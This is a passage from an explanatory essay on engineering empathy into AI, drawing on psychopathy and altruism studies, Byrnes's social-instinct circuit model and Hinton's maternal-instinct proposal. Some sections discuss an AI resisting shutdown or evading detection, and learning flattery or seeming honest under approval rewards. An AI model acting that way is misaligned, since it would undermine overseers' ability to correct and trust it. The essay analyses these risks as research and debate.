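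The evidence on pain is less clear. Alshukri, Lyons and colleagues (2024, *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy*) pressed on the fingernails of 23 people with strong psychopathic traits and 26 with weak ones. Those with strong traits said they felt less pain, but their skin responses were no different, though this measure was too unreliable during painful pressure for that to mean much. When the same people looked at pictures of injuries, those with strong traits had weaker skin responses and reported less empathy. The participants were university volunteers, and most probably had much milder traits than the offenders in other experiments.

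The reply about fear saves part of the argument but narrows it. Someone who pursues money, gets angry when thwarted and avoids hunger already has a lot at stake. If such a person doesn't care about others because of too little fear, then a designer would have to give a machine fear in particular, and needs such as recharging a battery would not be enough.

An agent may also have a link to others' feelings that seldom operates. In *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, Meffert and colleagues (2013) compared 18 offenders with 26 other men. The offenders responded more normally to films of hands once the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films felt. The researchers also touched the participants' own hands in the same ways to find which brain regions responded to the real experience. According to TherapyToronto's *Brain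 research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, a reprint of the press release, an offender who empathises only when it is useful might be good at charming victims and untroubled by hurting them.

This would support Man and Damasio's insistence that the link be obligatory, since an agent that could switch it off might do so whenever it got in the way. But the finding is based only on brain activity, and for that reason *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, calls Meffert and colleagues' interpretation somewhat speculative.

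A larger experiment gave a less hopeful result. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at photographs of injuries such as a finger caught in a door. When the 37 men with the highest psychopathy scores imagined the injuries happening to themselves, the brain regions usually involved in empathy for pain responded normally. These men's responses were abnormal when the injuries were happening to someone else, even when they were instructed to imagine that person's pain. Among them, those with the most callous personalities had a distinctive response in the ventral striatum, part of the reward system. They may have enjoyed the thought of someone else's pain, but the ventral striatum responds to too many things for a scan to show this.

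The experiments may disagree because their instructions differed. Meffert and colleagues asked offenders to feel what another person felt, whereas Decety and colleagues asked them only to imagine the injury happening to someone else. Both experiments suggest that offenders with psychopathy can respond to their own pain, or at least to the thought of it, without responding automatically to another person's. These offenders resemble Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents, which had needs of their own and could observe the Partner's need but gained nothing by helping.

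### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Marsh's laboratory also studies people at the other extreme, including those who donate a kidney to a stranger. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, these donors have a larger right amygdala than other people and respond more strongly to frightened faces. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* notes that people with psychopathy respond less than most people to such faces.

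In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, O'Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019) tested whether donors respond to a stranger's distress as they do to their own. They scanned 29 donors and 28 other people while they watched a stranger wait for and then receive painful pressure on a thumbnail, and later while they went through the same thing themselves. The researchers trained a program to distinguish painful from painless trials in one situation, using the scans, and tested it on the other. In parts of the anterior insula, it transferred better in donors, both for pain and for the fearful wait, so donors' brains seem to represent a stranger's distress and their own more similarly than other people's brains do.

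The researchers then asked everyone to imagine how the stranger felt. The difference between the groups disappeared for pain but not for fear. Donors may therefore be better than others at sharing fear, but with pain, the difference may mainly be that they imagine how the stranger feels without being asked.

Donors seemed to be less sensitive to pain, though one might expect them to be unusually sensitive if care came from being vulnerable oneself. O'Connell and colleagues had to press the donors' thumbnails about 50% harder to make the pressure feel equally painful to both groups. People with strong psychopathic traits also reported less pain from pressure, so low sensitivity to pain can accompany either unusual concern for others or very little.

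Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, measured how much other people's welfare counts for such altruists. They compared 207 ordinary adults with 347 people who had donated a kidney, part of their liver or bone marrow, rescued someone at great risk to themselves, or done humanitarian aid work. Some participants pictured the hundred people closest to them, ranked from 1 to 100, and chose between keeping money and giving it to someone on the list. The amount that people give up usually falls with distance:

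amount = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *V* is what a person would give up with no discount for distance, *N* is the other's place on the list, and *k* is how quickly generosity falls as *N* rises. If *V* is $80, the person gives up about $11 for the hundredth person on the list when *k* is 0.06, and $32 when *k* is 0.015. Rhoads and colleagues estimated that *k* was about a quarter as large in people who had donated a kidney to a stranger as in ordinary adults. The fraction 1/(1 + *kN*) has much the same role as *w* in Yoshida and Man's formula, so the donors behave as though they had a larger coupling weight for strangers.

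The altruists did not seem to help in order to relieve their own discomfort. People in four of the six groups, including the rescuers and both kinds of kidney donor, reported less personal distress in emergencies than ordinary adults did. This is some evidence against the idea that harm to others must feel like harm to oneself. The donors' brains respond to a stranger's fear much as they do to their own, but the donors apparently stay calm enough to help. An agent whose drive rose steeply at every sign of suffering might learn to avoid people who suffer instead of helping them.

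Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 kidney donors with 58 other people. The donors cared more about preventing harm and about helping everyone impartially, but they were no more willing to harm some people for the benefit of others.

These comparisons cannot show what made the altruists different. Donating a kidney might change how someone answers a questionnaire, and donor programmes choose people partly for their health. Still, the altruists and the offenders differ in how much another person's distress affects them, and there is no sign that the altruists have greater needs of their own.

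### Self-protection and suffering

An agent with needs may put itself first even when it also cares about others. Suppose both of Yoshida and Man's agents are Low and *w*, the weight the Possessor gives to the Partner's need, is 0.5. The Possessor eats, because the total drive is then 1.55, compared with 3.02 if it passes the food. Looking one step ahead, it would feed the Partner first only if the Partner's need counted for more than its own (*w* > 1).

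Shutdown is a harder case. A vulnerable agent avoids states from which it cannot recover, and it may treat shutdown as one of them. If the person who wants to switch it off is not in distress, coupling gives the agent no reason to accept. Crable points out that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to evade detection, and the threat would matter more to an agent whose highest goal was self-preservation.

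Man and Damasio think robots with feelings would not be dangerous as long as they also had empathy. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) concede that "an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction", but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. Neither claim has experimental support. Yoshida and Man's agents had no way to resist their programmers, and sharing vulnerabilities with others doesn't make people readily agree to die.

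A machine with needs might also suffer. Man and Damasio want machines with an equivalent of feelings, and if they succeeded, a large drive would presumably feel bad to the machine. Coupling would add other people's distress to its own. A Possessor with High energy has a drive of 0.05 when uncoupled, but 1.55 when *w* is 0.5 and the Partner's energy is Low. A machine coupled to thousands of people would nearly always register distress from at least one of them.

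A number in a reward formula is not evidence of suffering, and few people would worry that agents as simple as Yoshida and Man's suffer. But if such machines feel nothing, feeling cannot be what keeps them from doing harm, and the vulnerability argument loses the premise that distinguishes it from an argument for ordinary reward design. If they do feel, their designers would be trying to make them kind by making them able to suffer.

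## What would copying the brain's social instincts require?

Yoshida and Man's agents helped each other only because the programmers had included a partner's hunger in the reward. If mammals are born with a similar link, their genes must build it differently, because a brain has to learn from experience what hunger or sadness looks like in someone else. Byrnes has worked out how this might happen in enough detail for a programmer to try copying it. The copy would need signals that work like feelings and a way to use them to read others' feelings. It would also need a rule for whose feelings matter, and the rule Byrnes proposes produces spite as well as compassion. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about the brain systems behind the early steps of his proposal, but nobody has found the cells for the steps that would make one person care about another.

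### Innate drives and learned concepts

In Byrnes's model, the cortex and the rest of the Learning Subsystem learn from experience, while the genes specify the circuits of the Steering Subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem contains the innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating good when an animal is hungry. These drives serve as a reward function does in reinforcement learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) connects the name "Steering" to the worm-like ancestor of modern animals, whose simple nervous system could steer it towards food and away from enemies.

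In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), Byrnes argues that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives. Programmers building an AI that learns as the brain does would have to write its reward function, and he expects the wrong one to produce a machine indifferent to people. They would have little research to guide them. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which signals should drive the learning.

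A drive for compassion is harder to build than a drive to eat. Hormones in the blood can signal to the hypothalamus that the body is short of food, but no hormone signals that a friend is sad. The observer's cortex may represent the friend's sadness, but it develops its own patterns for doing so, and these differ between brains. Byrnes compares them to unlabelled database entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The genes cannot connect the pattern for a sad friend to a circuit in the hypothalamus, because that pattern is not fixed in advance. He calls this the symbol grounding problem. He adds in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that learning alone does not solve it, because a learning algorithm needs some signal that shows when it is right.

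The problem would disappear if social drives were not innate. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024), a machine-learning paper, mentions that people might learn to want acceptance because, as small children, they notice that social cues are connected with being fed. Byrnes thinks the wish for admiration is innate because children crave it very early, even when it brings them nothing else. He says adults would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. These are everyday observations, and a strong habit from childhood might produce much the same behavior. But *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* also shows that an innate drive is possible in principle, because its system could detect concepts specified in advance in a freshly trained network without knowing what kind of data the network would receive.

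### Reading a friend's sadness

Byrnes published his solution in 2024 and rewrote its middle steps in May 2026 to remove what he called errors and muddled thinking. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* begins with crude detectors in the brainstem. A spider detector might respond to anything that scuttles, so it would fire at a centipede and miss a motionless spider. Other detectors respond to the faces, voices, touch or walk of members of the same species. When one of these fires, it triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, a brief, involuntary shift of attention.

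The next step is to extend a reaction to things the detectors can't pick up. Byrnes proposes that small groups of cells, which he calls short-term predictors, learn to predict a signal in the Steering Subsystem from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. After a few frights, a predictor links the concept of a spider with alarm. Hearing that there is a spider behind you then causes real alarm, even though no detector has fired. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the predictor has to be able to trigger the innate reaction, because if alarm depended only on the detector, you would feel better as soon as you shut your eyes and would learn to deal with spiders that way.

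One critic objected that the predictor would link alarm to everything else on your mind, so if a spider landed on a friend, you would become afraid of the friend. Byrnes more or less accepts this, but thinks the effect of one incident may be too weak to notice and would fade after uneventful meetings with the friend.

The Steering Subsystem also controls when each predictor learns. Byrnes gives the example of goslings, which follow whatever eye-catching object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually their mother but sometimes a boot. He suggests that a predictor learns what the object looks like during those hours and then permanently stops learning. For social feelings, he proposes predictors that learn only while a person attends to their own body. One would learn which patterns in the cortex go with the person's own displeasure. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe,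 a simple program that AI researchers train to detect a concept in a network's activations.

When you see a friend in tears, the social attention reflex turns your attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body. Your concept of sadness then no longer has to match how you feel, so your association between tears and sadness activates it. The predictor that learned from your own displeasure responds to the concept as usual. Because the reflex is active, the Steering Subsystem treats this response as information about your friend. A fixed circuit can therefore react to her sadness without containing a concept of her or of tears.

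This is close to Quattrocki and Friston's idea that the brain gives less weight to its own body's signals while it works out what someone else feels. Byrnes adds control over learning, which addresses his own objection to the claim that empathy develops by default. In the example of the child watching a friend eat cake, the expected reward halved each time no reward came. If the predictor does not learn while the child attends to the friend, its response stays at 2 no matter how often they meet.

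All of this can happen without you sharing your friend's sadness, so the process is a quick, involuntary form of cognitive empathy. Byrnes thinks affective empathy develops from it when the predictor's response is strong and lasts long enough for your own feelings to follow.

A commenter proposed a simpler mechanism, in which the brain detects emotions directly from faces. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, and the commenter then suggested that tones of voice could also serve as cues. Byrnes allows that a rat's happy squeak might directly trigger reward in another rat. A short-term predictor could then extend the reaction to anything the listener associates with the squeak, just as it extends alarm from the sight of a spider to the word "spider". The simpler mechanism would struggle mainly with feelings that have no reliable outward sign, such as hidden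 disappointment.

### Compassion and spite

Knowing what someone feels does not determine whether you want it to continue. Byrnes therefore adds two more quantities. One runs from enemy to friend. The other is arousal, the jolt of alertness you feel on recognising someone, which reflects how much is at stake in dealing with them. In simplified form, the compassion/spite circuit is:

```
when a person catches my attention:
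    stop attending to my own body for a moment
    feeling = output of the predictor that learned from my own pleasure and displeasure
    reward  = friend × arousal × feeling
```

Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram without numbers, so the scales here are only for illustration. *Feeling* runs from −10 (misery) to 10 (delight), *friend* from −1 (a bitter enemy) to 1 (a close friend), and *arousal* from 0 to 1.

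Suppose a close friend has lost her job and her *feeling* is −8. With *arousal* at 0.5, your reward is 1 × 0.5 × −8 = −4. If you cheer her up to −2, your reward rises to −1, so you learn to comfort her. If the same thing happens to someone you hate, your reward is −1 × 0.5 × −8 = 4. Cheering him up to −2 would reduce it to 1, so you learn to leave him miserable or make things worse. *Arousal* changes the size of the reward but not its sign. You may like your boss no more than your neighbour, but if your boss raises *arousal* to 0.9, the same misery makes your reward −7.2.

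The product *friend* × *arousal* has the same role as the weight *w* in homeostatic coupling, except that it can be negative. Byrnes does not specify exactly how the brain sets *friend*. He suggests it rises when someone's presence coincides with good things, such as food when you are hungry, and he expects many other innate circuits to affect it.

### Does the machine need feelings?

The predictor learns from the agent's own pleasure and displeasure, so an exact copy of this circuit would work only in an agent that had something like them. Byrnes starts from innate circuits, but his proposal therefore also draws on the interoceptive account of empathy. The findings from people born unable to feel pain fit his proposal fairly well. A predictor for pain would have had nothing to learn from, and they found silent clips of accidents less unpleasant than other people did. They could still recognise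 a pained face, perhaps because they had learned enough from other kinds of distress.

An agent could meet this requirement without being vulnerable in Man and Damasio's sense, because it would need a signal for how well things were going but not a body that could break down. But the agent would also have to link that signal to the outward signs of human feeling. Byrnes thinks people learn that smiles go with pleasure partly by noticing their own smiles, and a machine without a face could not learn it that way.

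In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers an alternative in which an AI watches a great deal of video and forms its own concepts of human emotions, and programmers then find those concepts inside the network and label them. He currently leans towards this method, which might remove the need for the AI to have feelings, though he is unsure. But if the programmers keep using the labels to train the AI, it will eventually reach new situations where the labels no longer capture what they intended. If they stop, the AI's concepts will change as it learns, and the old labels will lose their meaning. A person's body partly solves this second problem by supplying fresh examples of pleasure and displeasure every day.

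A third method would be to write the emotional concepts by hand. Byrnes doubts this makes sense, because a concept like sadness consists mostly of its connections to everything else a person knows. All three methods would benefit from a complete working model of human emotions, which does not exist.

### The wish for approval

People set off your social attention reflex most strongly when they look you in the eye or speak to you, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. You therefore learn above all how to make people feel good while they are thinking about you. Byrnes believes that this is where the wish for approval comes from. *Social drives 1* sorts the circuit's rewards accordingly:

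| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but he does not count the elegance as evidence, because evolution could just as easily have produced several circuits.

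In Byrnes's experience, strong sympathy and a strong wish for approval often don't occur in the same person, though they might be expected to if one circuit produced both. He explains this by saying that the circuit fires in different situations in different people. Someone who hardly notices a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of the circuit's rewards from being noticed, and will come to care more about approval than about other people's happiness. He predicts that people with low arousal tend to be like this, though he has not checked. He attributes some psychopathy to arousal so low that both rewards almost disappear, while drives such as hunger keep their normal strength.

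According to *Social drives 2* (2025), Approval Reward underlies much of social life, including the desire to help, the pursuit of status and the habit of following the norms of people one admires. Because predictors can trigger innate reactions, even imagining someone's approval is slightly rewarding. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, and he equates the feeling with pride.

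One commenter doubted that a wish for approval could explain why people punish those who break norms. Unless others already expect people to punish what they dislike, the commenter argued, punishing a liar doesn't show them that you value honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes answered with the example of two sisters who want different dinners. Each makes the other's evening worse, so they begin to treat each other as enemies and get angry. Everyone learns that anger reveals what a person values, and people can then win approval by getting angry at the right things. The commenter found this plausible, but the explanation depends on how *friend* changes, which Byrnes has not worked out.

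In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the common view that people inherit mechanisms specialised for social rules, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution instead. Byrnes's account is partly compatible with hers, because his innate circuit contains no rules and people learn from others what earns approval. But if culture also supplied the motive to comply, a copy of the circuit would leave out part of what makes people behave well.

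### Choosing what to copy

Byrnes does not recommend copying the whole circuit. A designer could keep *friend* always positive, which would remove both kinds of reward for hostility. He is not worried that such an AI would fail to stand up to bullies, since sympathy for their victims would give it enough reason to. But the AI would read other people's emotions through its own, so one that never felt spite might misread spiteful people. Byrnes has considered keeping spite at a very low level, or including it only during training.

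In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that a powerful AI whose only social motive was sympathy might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, because it would want people to feel pleasure regardless of what they wanted. A weaker one might stop paying attention to people who were suffering. Suppose a friend loses her job. Cheering her up raises your reward from −4 to −1, but thinking about something else would raise it to 0. People can also escape by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite human. A reward function that encourages these escapes reproduces personal distress. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people attend to a suffering friend at all. He thinks they do so partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion, and partly because anxiety holds their attention.

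Approval Reward helps support sympathy and makes people respect what others want, but it also encourages flattery and blame-avoidance. Byrnes expects that an AI rewarded whenever a particular person was pleased with it would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because how it came across would immediately affect that person's reaction.

An AI much more powerful than people might also have no fear of getting caught. Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether approval would still restrain it. He points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither will catch them. He concludes that pride can survive a large imbalance of power, but not automatically. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* (2025), he wrote that he had "strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on AGI".

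The detectors would influence whom the AI cared about. Programmers could build them from existing software that recognises human faces and speech. If the AI's reactions extended too widely, it might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears, and if they extended too narrowly, it might ignore some people altogether. Byrnes is inclined to tune the detectors to humans and leave out animals, because most people want animals treated well when they don't have to give anything up for it. Animals would then do badly whenever treating them well required a sacrifice.

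### Evidence and guesswork

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the proposal goes on.

| Part of the proposal | Where he would look in the brain | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors | Superior colliculus, which processes visual information in the midbrain, and other sensory areas of the brainstem | "Rock-solid" |
| Short-term predictors | Amygdala, lateral septum, nucleus accumbens, parts of the cortex | "Rock-solid" |
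| Control of attention and learning | Probably pathways that use acetylcholine, details unknown | Feels "pretty good" about it |
| Reading another's feelings | Perhaps the cingulate or medial prefrontal cortex, or the insula | Feels "pretty good" about it, but less sure |
| Compassion/spite circuit | Probably the medial hypothalamus | Speculative and "oversimplified at best" |

Experiments on rodents have shown that cells in the hypothalamus can drive innate social behaviour, as the galanin cells do for parenting. But Byrnes's confidence that animals have special detectors for members of their own species rests less on direct neural evidence than on the fact that nearly all animals have innate ways of mating, fighting or huddling with each other. The evidence for the later steps is even weaker. Activity in the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that controls arousal, can rise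 and fall within half a second, which is fast enough for his circuit but does not show that arousal multiplies compassion. He describes the cells behind the *friend* quantity as "not yet known to science".

Carrillo and colleagues' recordings come closest to testing how one animal might recognize another's feelings. A program trained on a rat's own pain could detect another rat's pain only from the few cells that clearly responded to both. Byrnes's predictor would have no obvious way to find such cells, because it learns only from the animal's own feelings, and cells that respond only to the animal's own pain predict those well. His proposal could still work if the predictor received input only from cells that represent pain as a general concept, or if a faint response were enough.

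Byrnes cites the experiment in which rats freed only companions they felt friendly towards as evidence that rodents help selectively. The later experiments with a divider weaken this evidence because they suggest that the original rats may have been avoiding company they disliked, rather than enjoying a stranger's distress or being indifferent to it. Byrnes says he does not need his circuit to explain rats' helping anyway.

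People do not always act according to the sign of *friend* either. A commenter on *Social drives 1* cited a survey in Afghanistan where 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not. Byrnes replied that people can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and a friend within a second or two, depending on what they attend to, and that some take pride in showing mercy. The survey is weak evidence against his account, because people may spare a prisoner out of duty rather than compassion. But if the sign of *friend* can change that quickly, the circuit is compatible with almost any reaction to an enemy.

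The commenter also asked about envy, since people can resent a friend's success without regarding the friend as an enemy. Byrnes used to class envy as a social instinct but now classes it as frustrated craving, like missing the juice you usually have with lunch. The commenter found each answer sensible but felt that Byrnes was "adding more gears" to the model as he went along. One of the experiments the commenter suggested would prompt people to think about admirable and blameworthy sides of the same person in quick succession, while sensors recorded the muscles used for smiling and frowning. If friendship and enmity suppress each other, as Byrnes supposes, the two sets of muscles should rarely be active together.

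Byrnes acknowledged the danger of inventing explanations after the fact, but doubted that this test would settle much. He could explain either result, because nobody can be sure what a person is thinking about at a given moment or how facial muscles correspond to cells in the hypothalamus. The proposal is therefore difficult to refute by watching how people behave, and the best chance of testing it is to find the cells.

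### What a map of the cells leaves out

Neuroscientists have already found some cells that matter for care, including those in the medial preoptic area that the mice in Sun and colleagues' study used when caring for both pups and stressed adults. Byrnes guessed that the social attention reflex might depend on cells in this area, because many of its cell groups take part in social behaviour. He has since said that cells further to the side in the hypothalamus may be a better match for such a fast reflex.

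Even if the guess is right, a map of the cells would not show what they compute. The shared cells might produce the social attention reflex, in which case a mouse without them would pay less attention to other mice and groom them less. Or they might respond to the smell of a stressed animal and drive grooming directly. Silencing the cells would have the same effect in both cases. But in the first, an engineer would need to copy control over attention and predictors that learn from the agent's own feelings, while in the second, the copy would be little more than a smell detector and a grooming routine.

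Researchers understand hunger better than social drives. One group of cells in the hypothalamus becomes active when an animal is underfed, producing the sensation of hunger, making food rewarding, lowering fertility and dulling pain. A neighbouring group is active when the animal has eaten enough, and each group inhibits the other. Byrnes hopes for a similar account of social drives and expects friendship and enmity to involve a similar pair of cell groups. He suggests first finding a detector for members of the animal's own species, such as a face detector, and then studying each group of cells that receives its output. He also thinks a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain could be available within years. It would narrow the search considerably, but it would not show what signals the connections carry or when learning switches off.

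To identify the computation, researchers would have to change its inputs one at a time. If Byrnes is right, a mouse that has never been restrained should respond less to a companion fresh from a restraint tube than a mouse that has, provided restraint feels unlike anything the first mouse has experienced. The reward signal should also fall when a mouse notices a cage-mate's distress and rise when it notices a rival's. Sun and colleagues measured dopamine while mice groomed, when the companion may already have been calming down. Measurements from the first moments of the encounter would be more informative. A rise at a rival's distress would be the more surprising result, because Byrnes has found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

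## Can the origin of empathy tell us how to design it?

Byrnes wants to copy circuits that evolved in mammals, and Man and Damasio want machines to start with staying alive, as living things did. They all infer how to build empathy from how it arose. Evolutionary history supports that inference less than it seems to. It shows that care is possible, but only experiments can show which mechanism produces care, or whether a machine could care without it. Hinton's call for AI with maternal instincts is a good test case because it rests almost entirely on one comparison with nature.

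### Possible, sufficient or necessary

Someone who says "empathy arose this way, so build it this way" could be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a designer could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Care is possible | One kind of creature that cares | The goal is not hopeless |
| A certain mechanism is sufficient for care | Care appears when someone adds the mechanism to a system that lacked it | Copying the mechanism is one way to succeed |
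| A certain mechanism is necessary for care | Care never occurs without the mechanism | Any design that omits it will fail |

The evolutionary history of empathy cannot show that any mechanism is sufficient to produce it, because the origin of a behaviour does not identify the mechanism that produces it now. That history also provides no evidence about creatures with a different one, so it cannot show that any mechanism is necessary.

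Evolutionary history narrows the search for a design a little. If an ancestor did not care for others and its descendants do, some change between them was enough to produce care. But it was enough in an animal that already had hunger, pain and a body to look after. The same change might do nothing in a machine that starts without these.

Parental care has evolved many times. Burying beetles raise their larvae on the carcass of a mouse or bird and feed them mouth to mouth when they beg. They do this without a hypothalamus or oxytocin-driven nursing. Their behavior isn't generally considered compassion, but it shows that biology very different from a mammal's can produce parental care.

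Experiments on living animals can tell us more than evolutionary history can. When Geng and colleagues activated certain amygdala cells, mice groomed companions that were not in pain, so activating those cells is close to sufficient for grooming, at least in mice. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents are better evidence of what is sufficient in a machine, though only for sharing food. That evidence came from building the agents.

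### Hinton's mothers and babies

Hinton presented his proposal at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He argued that any smart AI agent will soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). In his view, people will not be able to dominate such a system once it is more intelligent than they are. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AI maternal instincts, and he expected most caring AIs to keep them "because they don't want us to die". He admitted that he did not know how to build these instincts into AI (Shibu, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*).

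He has repeated the idea often since then. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes his reason for preferring AI mothers to AI assistants: "you can't fire your mother". At the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he again proposed modelling superintelligence on a mother with a helpless baby, according to Magdaleno's *KI als Mutter* (2026). But he now seems less sure that the instinct would last. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which relies on reports by the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that he asked whether a protective disposition could persist in a system able to change its own code. He also does not rely on maternal instincts alone. A week earlier, he had signed an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

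Hinton's talk of an "only" model sounds like a claim that nothing else could work, but he was more careful in a November 2025 interview. Asked whether anyone had started work on the idea, he answered "Not really", and added that there might be other ways to coexist with superintelligent AI but that he could not see one at present. This suggests he calls mothers and babies the "only" model because they are the one working example he knows.

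Another of his comparisons, of AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour its owners, shows a gap in the argument. It opens EFE's report, carried by ABC Color as *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). A tigress has maternal instincts too, but they lead her to protect her cubs, not her keeper. A strong instinct to care would not be enough in a machine unless people triggered it.

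### How much a baby controls

A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it does not decide when she weans it. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers showed that natural selection should often put mother and infant in conflict. Suppose another month of milk benefits the infant by *B* and reduces the survival of the mother's later offspring by *C*. She is equally related to all her offspring (½), so selection favours nursing as long as ½*B* > ½*C*, or *B* > *C*. The infant is fully related to itself but only half related to a full sibling, so selection favours infants that demand milk as long as *B* > ½*C*. If *C* is 10 and *B* falls steadily as the infant grows, the mother should stop when *B* reaches 10, while the infant should protest until *B* reaches 5. Between those points, the infant wants to keep nursing and the mother wants to stop, which she can do by walking away.

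Maternal care also depends on circumstances. Golden hamster mothers adjust the size of their litters by eating some of the pups, and burying beetles kill surplus larvae when the carcass is too small to feed them all. In 1984 Martin Daly and Margo Wilson surveyed anthropologists' records of infanticide in human societies. They found that it usually happened when the baby was weak or deformed, when the mother could not raise it, for instance because she had twins or no support, or when her husband was not the father. Hrdy has pointed out that human mothers who abandon a baby mostly do so in the first days, before they become attached to it.

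After that, many mothers make great sacrifices for their children, including children who will never be able to return the care. Their devotion supports Hinton's claim that strong and lasting care for a weaker being is possible. But the mammalian instinct as a whole is closer to a system for deciding how much to invest in each offspring. A faithful copy might include the conditions under which care stops. In mice, one such condition is hunger, which inhibits the parenting cells. The equivalent in a machine might be a shortage of computing power.

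A designer could leave those conditions out, and that would probably be wise. But there is no example of the resulting instinct in nature, so the success of real mothers would no longer be evidence that it works.

### Without shared genes

Mothers evolved to care for their young because the young carry their genes. *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), an anonymous article on the Chinese news portal 新浪网, uses this to object to Hinton. In the rule *rB* > *C*, the relatedness *r* between a person and a machine is zero, so *rB* is zero however large the benefit *B* is. The article concludes that an AI would have no inner reason to bear any cost *C* for people.

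The conclusion does not follow, because the rule describes which motives natural selection will spread, not which motives a creature can have. Parents love adopted children, and rats retrieve hundreds of pups that are not theirs. If an engineer builds the motive, natural selection doesn't have to produce it.

Shared genes both created the motive to care and preserved it, since lineages in which mothers stopped caring left fewer descendants. Nothing comparable preserves care in a machine, and competition might erode it. Suppose that half of all AI systems care about people, and that in each round of copying they make 1% fewer copies than indifferent systems because caring uses resources. After 100 rounds, only about 27% of systems would still care. Developers and customers could reverse this by choosing systems that treat people well, but they would need to be able to identify them.

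Hinton answers that a caring AI would want to go on caring. This is plausible when the AI deliberately chooses whether to keep caring. A mother offered a pill that would make her indifferent to her child would refuse it, because she would foresee what would happen to the child. But people also lose concern without deciding to, and a system that keeps learning could change in the same way.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested whether learned care can survive further learning. In a small simulated world, an agent has its own task, but people sometimes ask it for water, which may be clean or poisoned. A "mother" network supervises this "child" and teaches it how acceptable each action is to the person affected, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, making someone wait too long scores 0.2, and giving poisoned water scores 0. The mother network then stops supervising,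 and the child continues to learn.

Balogh uses the scores as a veto. As long as some action scores at least ½, the child may only choose among actions that do, however much reward the others offer. If the child instead multiplied each action's reward by its score, a large enough reward could outweigh a low score. Suppose serving a thirsty person earns 3 and scores 1, for a total of 3, while ignoring the person to get on with the task scores 0.2. If the task earned 10, ignoring the person would total 2, so the child would help. If the task earned 20, the total would be 4, and the child would let the person go thirsty. With the veto and a rule that blocked any update that would spoil the learned judgements, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

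However, the child keeps its care because the design prevents it from changing the veto, not because it wants to. Hinton's argument depends on the child choosing to keep the mechanism, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would. He does prove that an agent whose goals and inputs contain nothing about what happens to others learns exactly the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful. Care therefore has to come from outside the agent's own reward, as it did for Yoshida and Man's agents.

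### Hormones and stereotypes

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal AI is implausible because machines lack the physiology behind maternal feeling. If he means that particular molecules are necessary, the evidence is against him. Prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor still look after their young, and a program could imitate the hormone's gain control with a single number.

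Thagard's objection is more serious if he means that caring depends on having a body to regulate. Even then, people born unable to feel pain often respond to it in others, though they still have other bodily needs. A post quoted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but does not rest the argument on biochemistry alone. It adds that simulated emotion is strategic. A machine might display sympathy because doing so works, and stop as soon as something else worked better. This worry is about the machine's motives, so it would apply equally to a robot made of living cells. Hinton could reply that he needs an AI that reliably acts for people's good, whether or not it feels anything. He would then be asking for a well-chosen goal, and the comparison with mothers would be little help in working out how to give an AI that goal.

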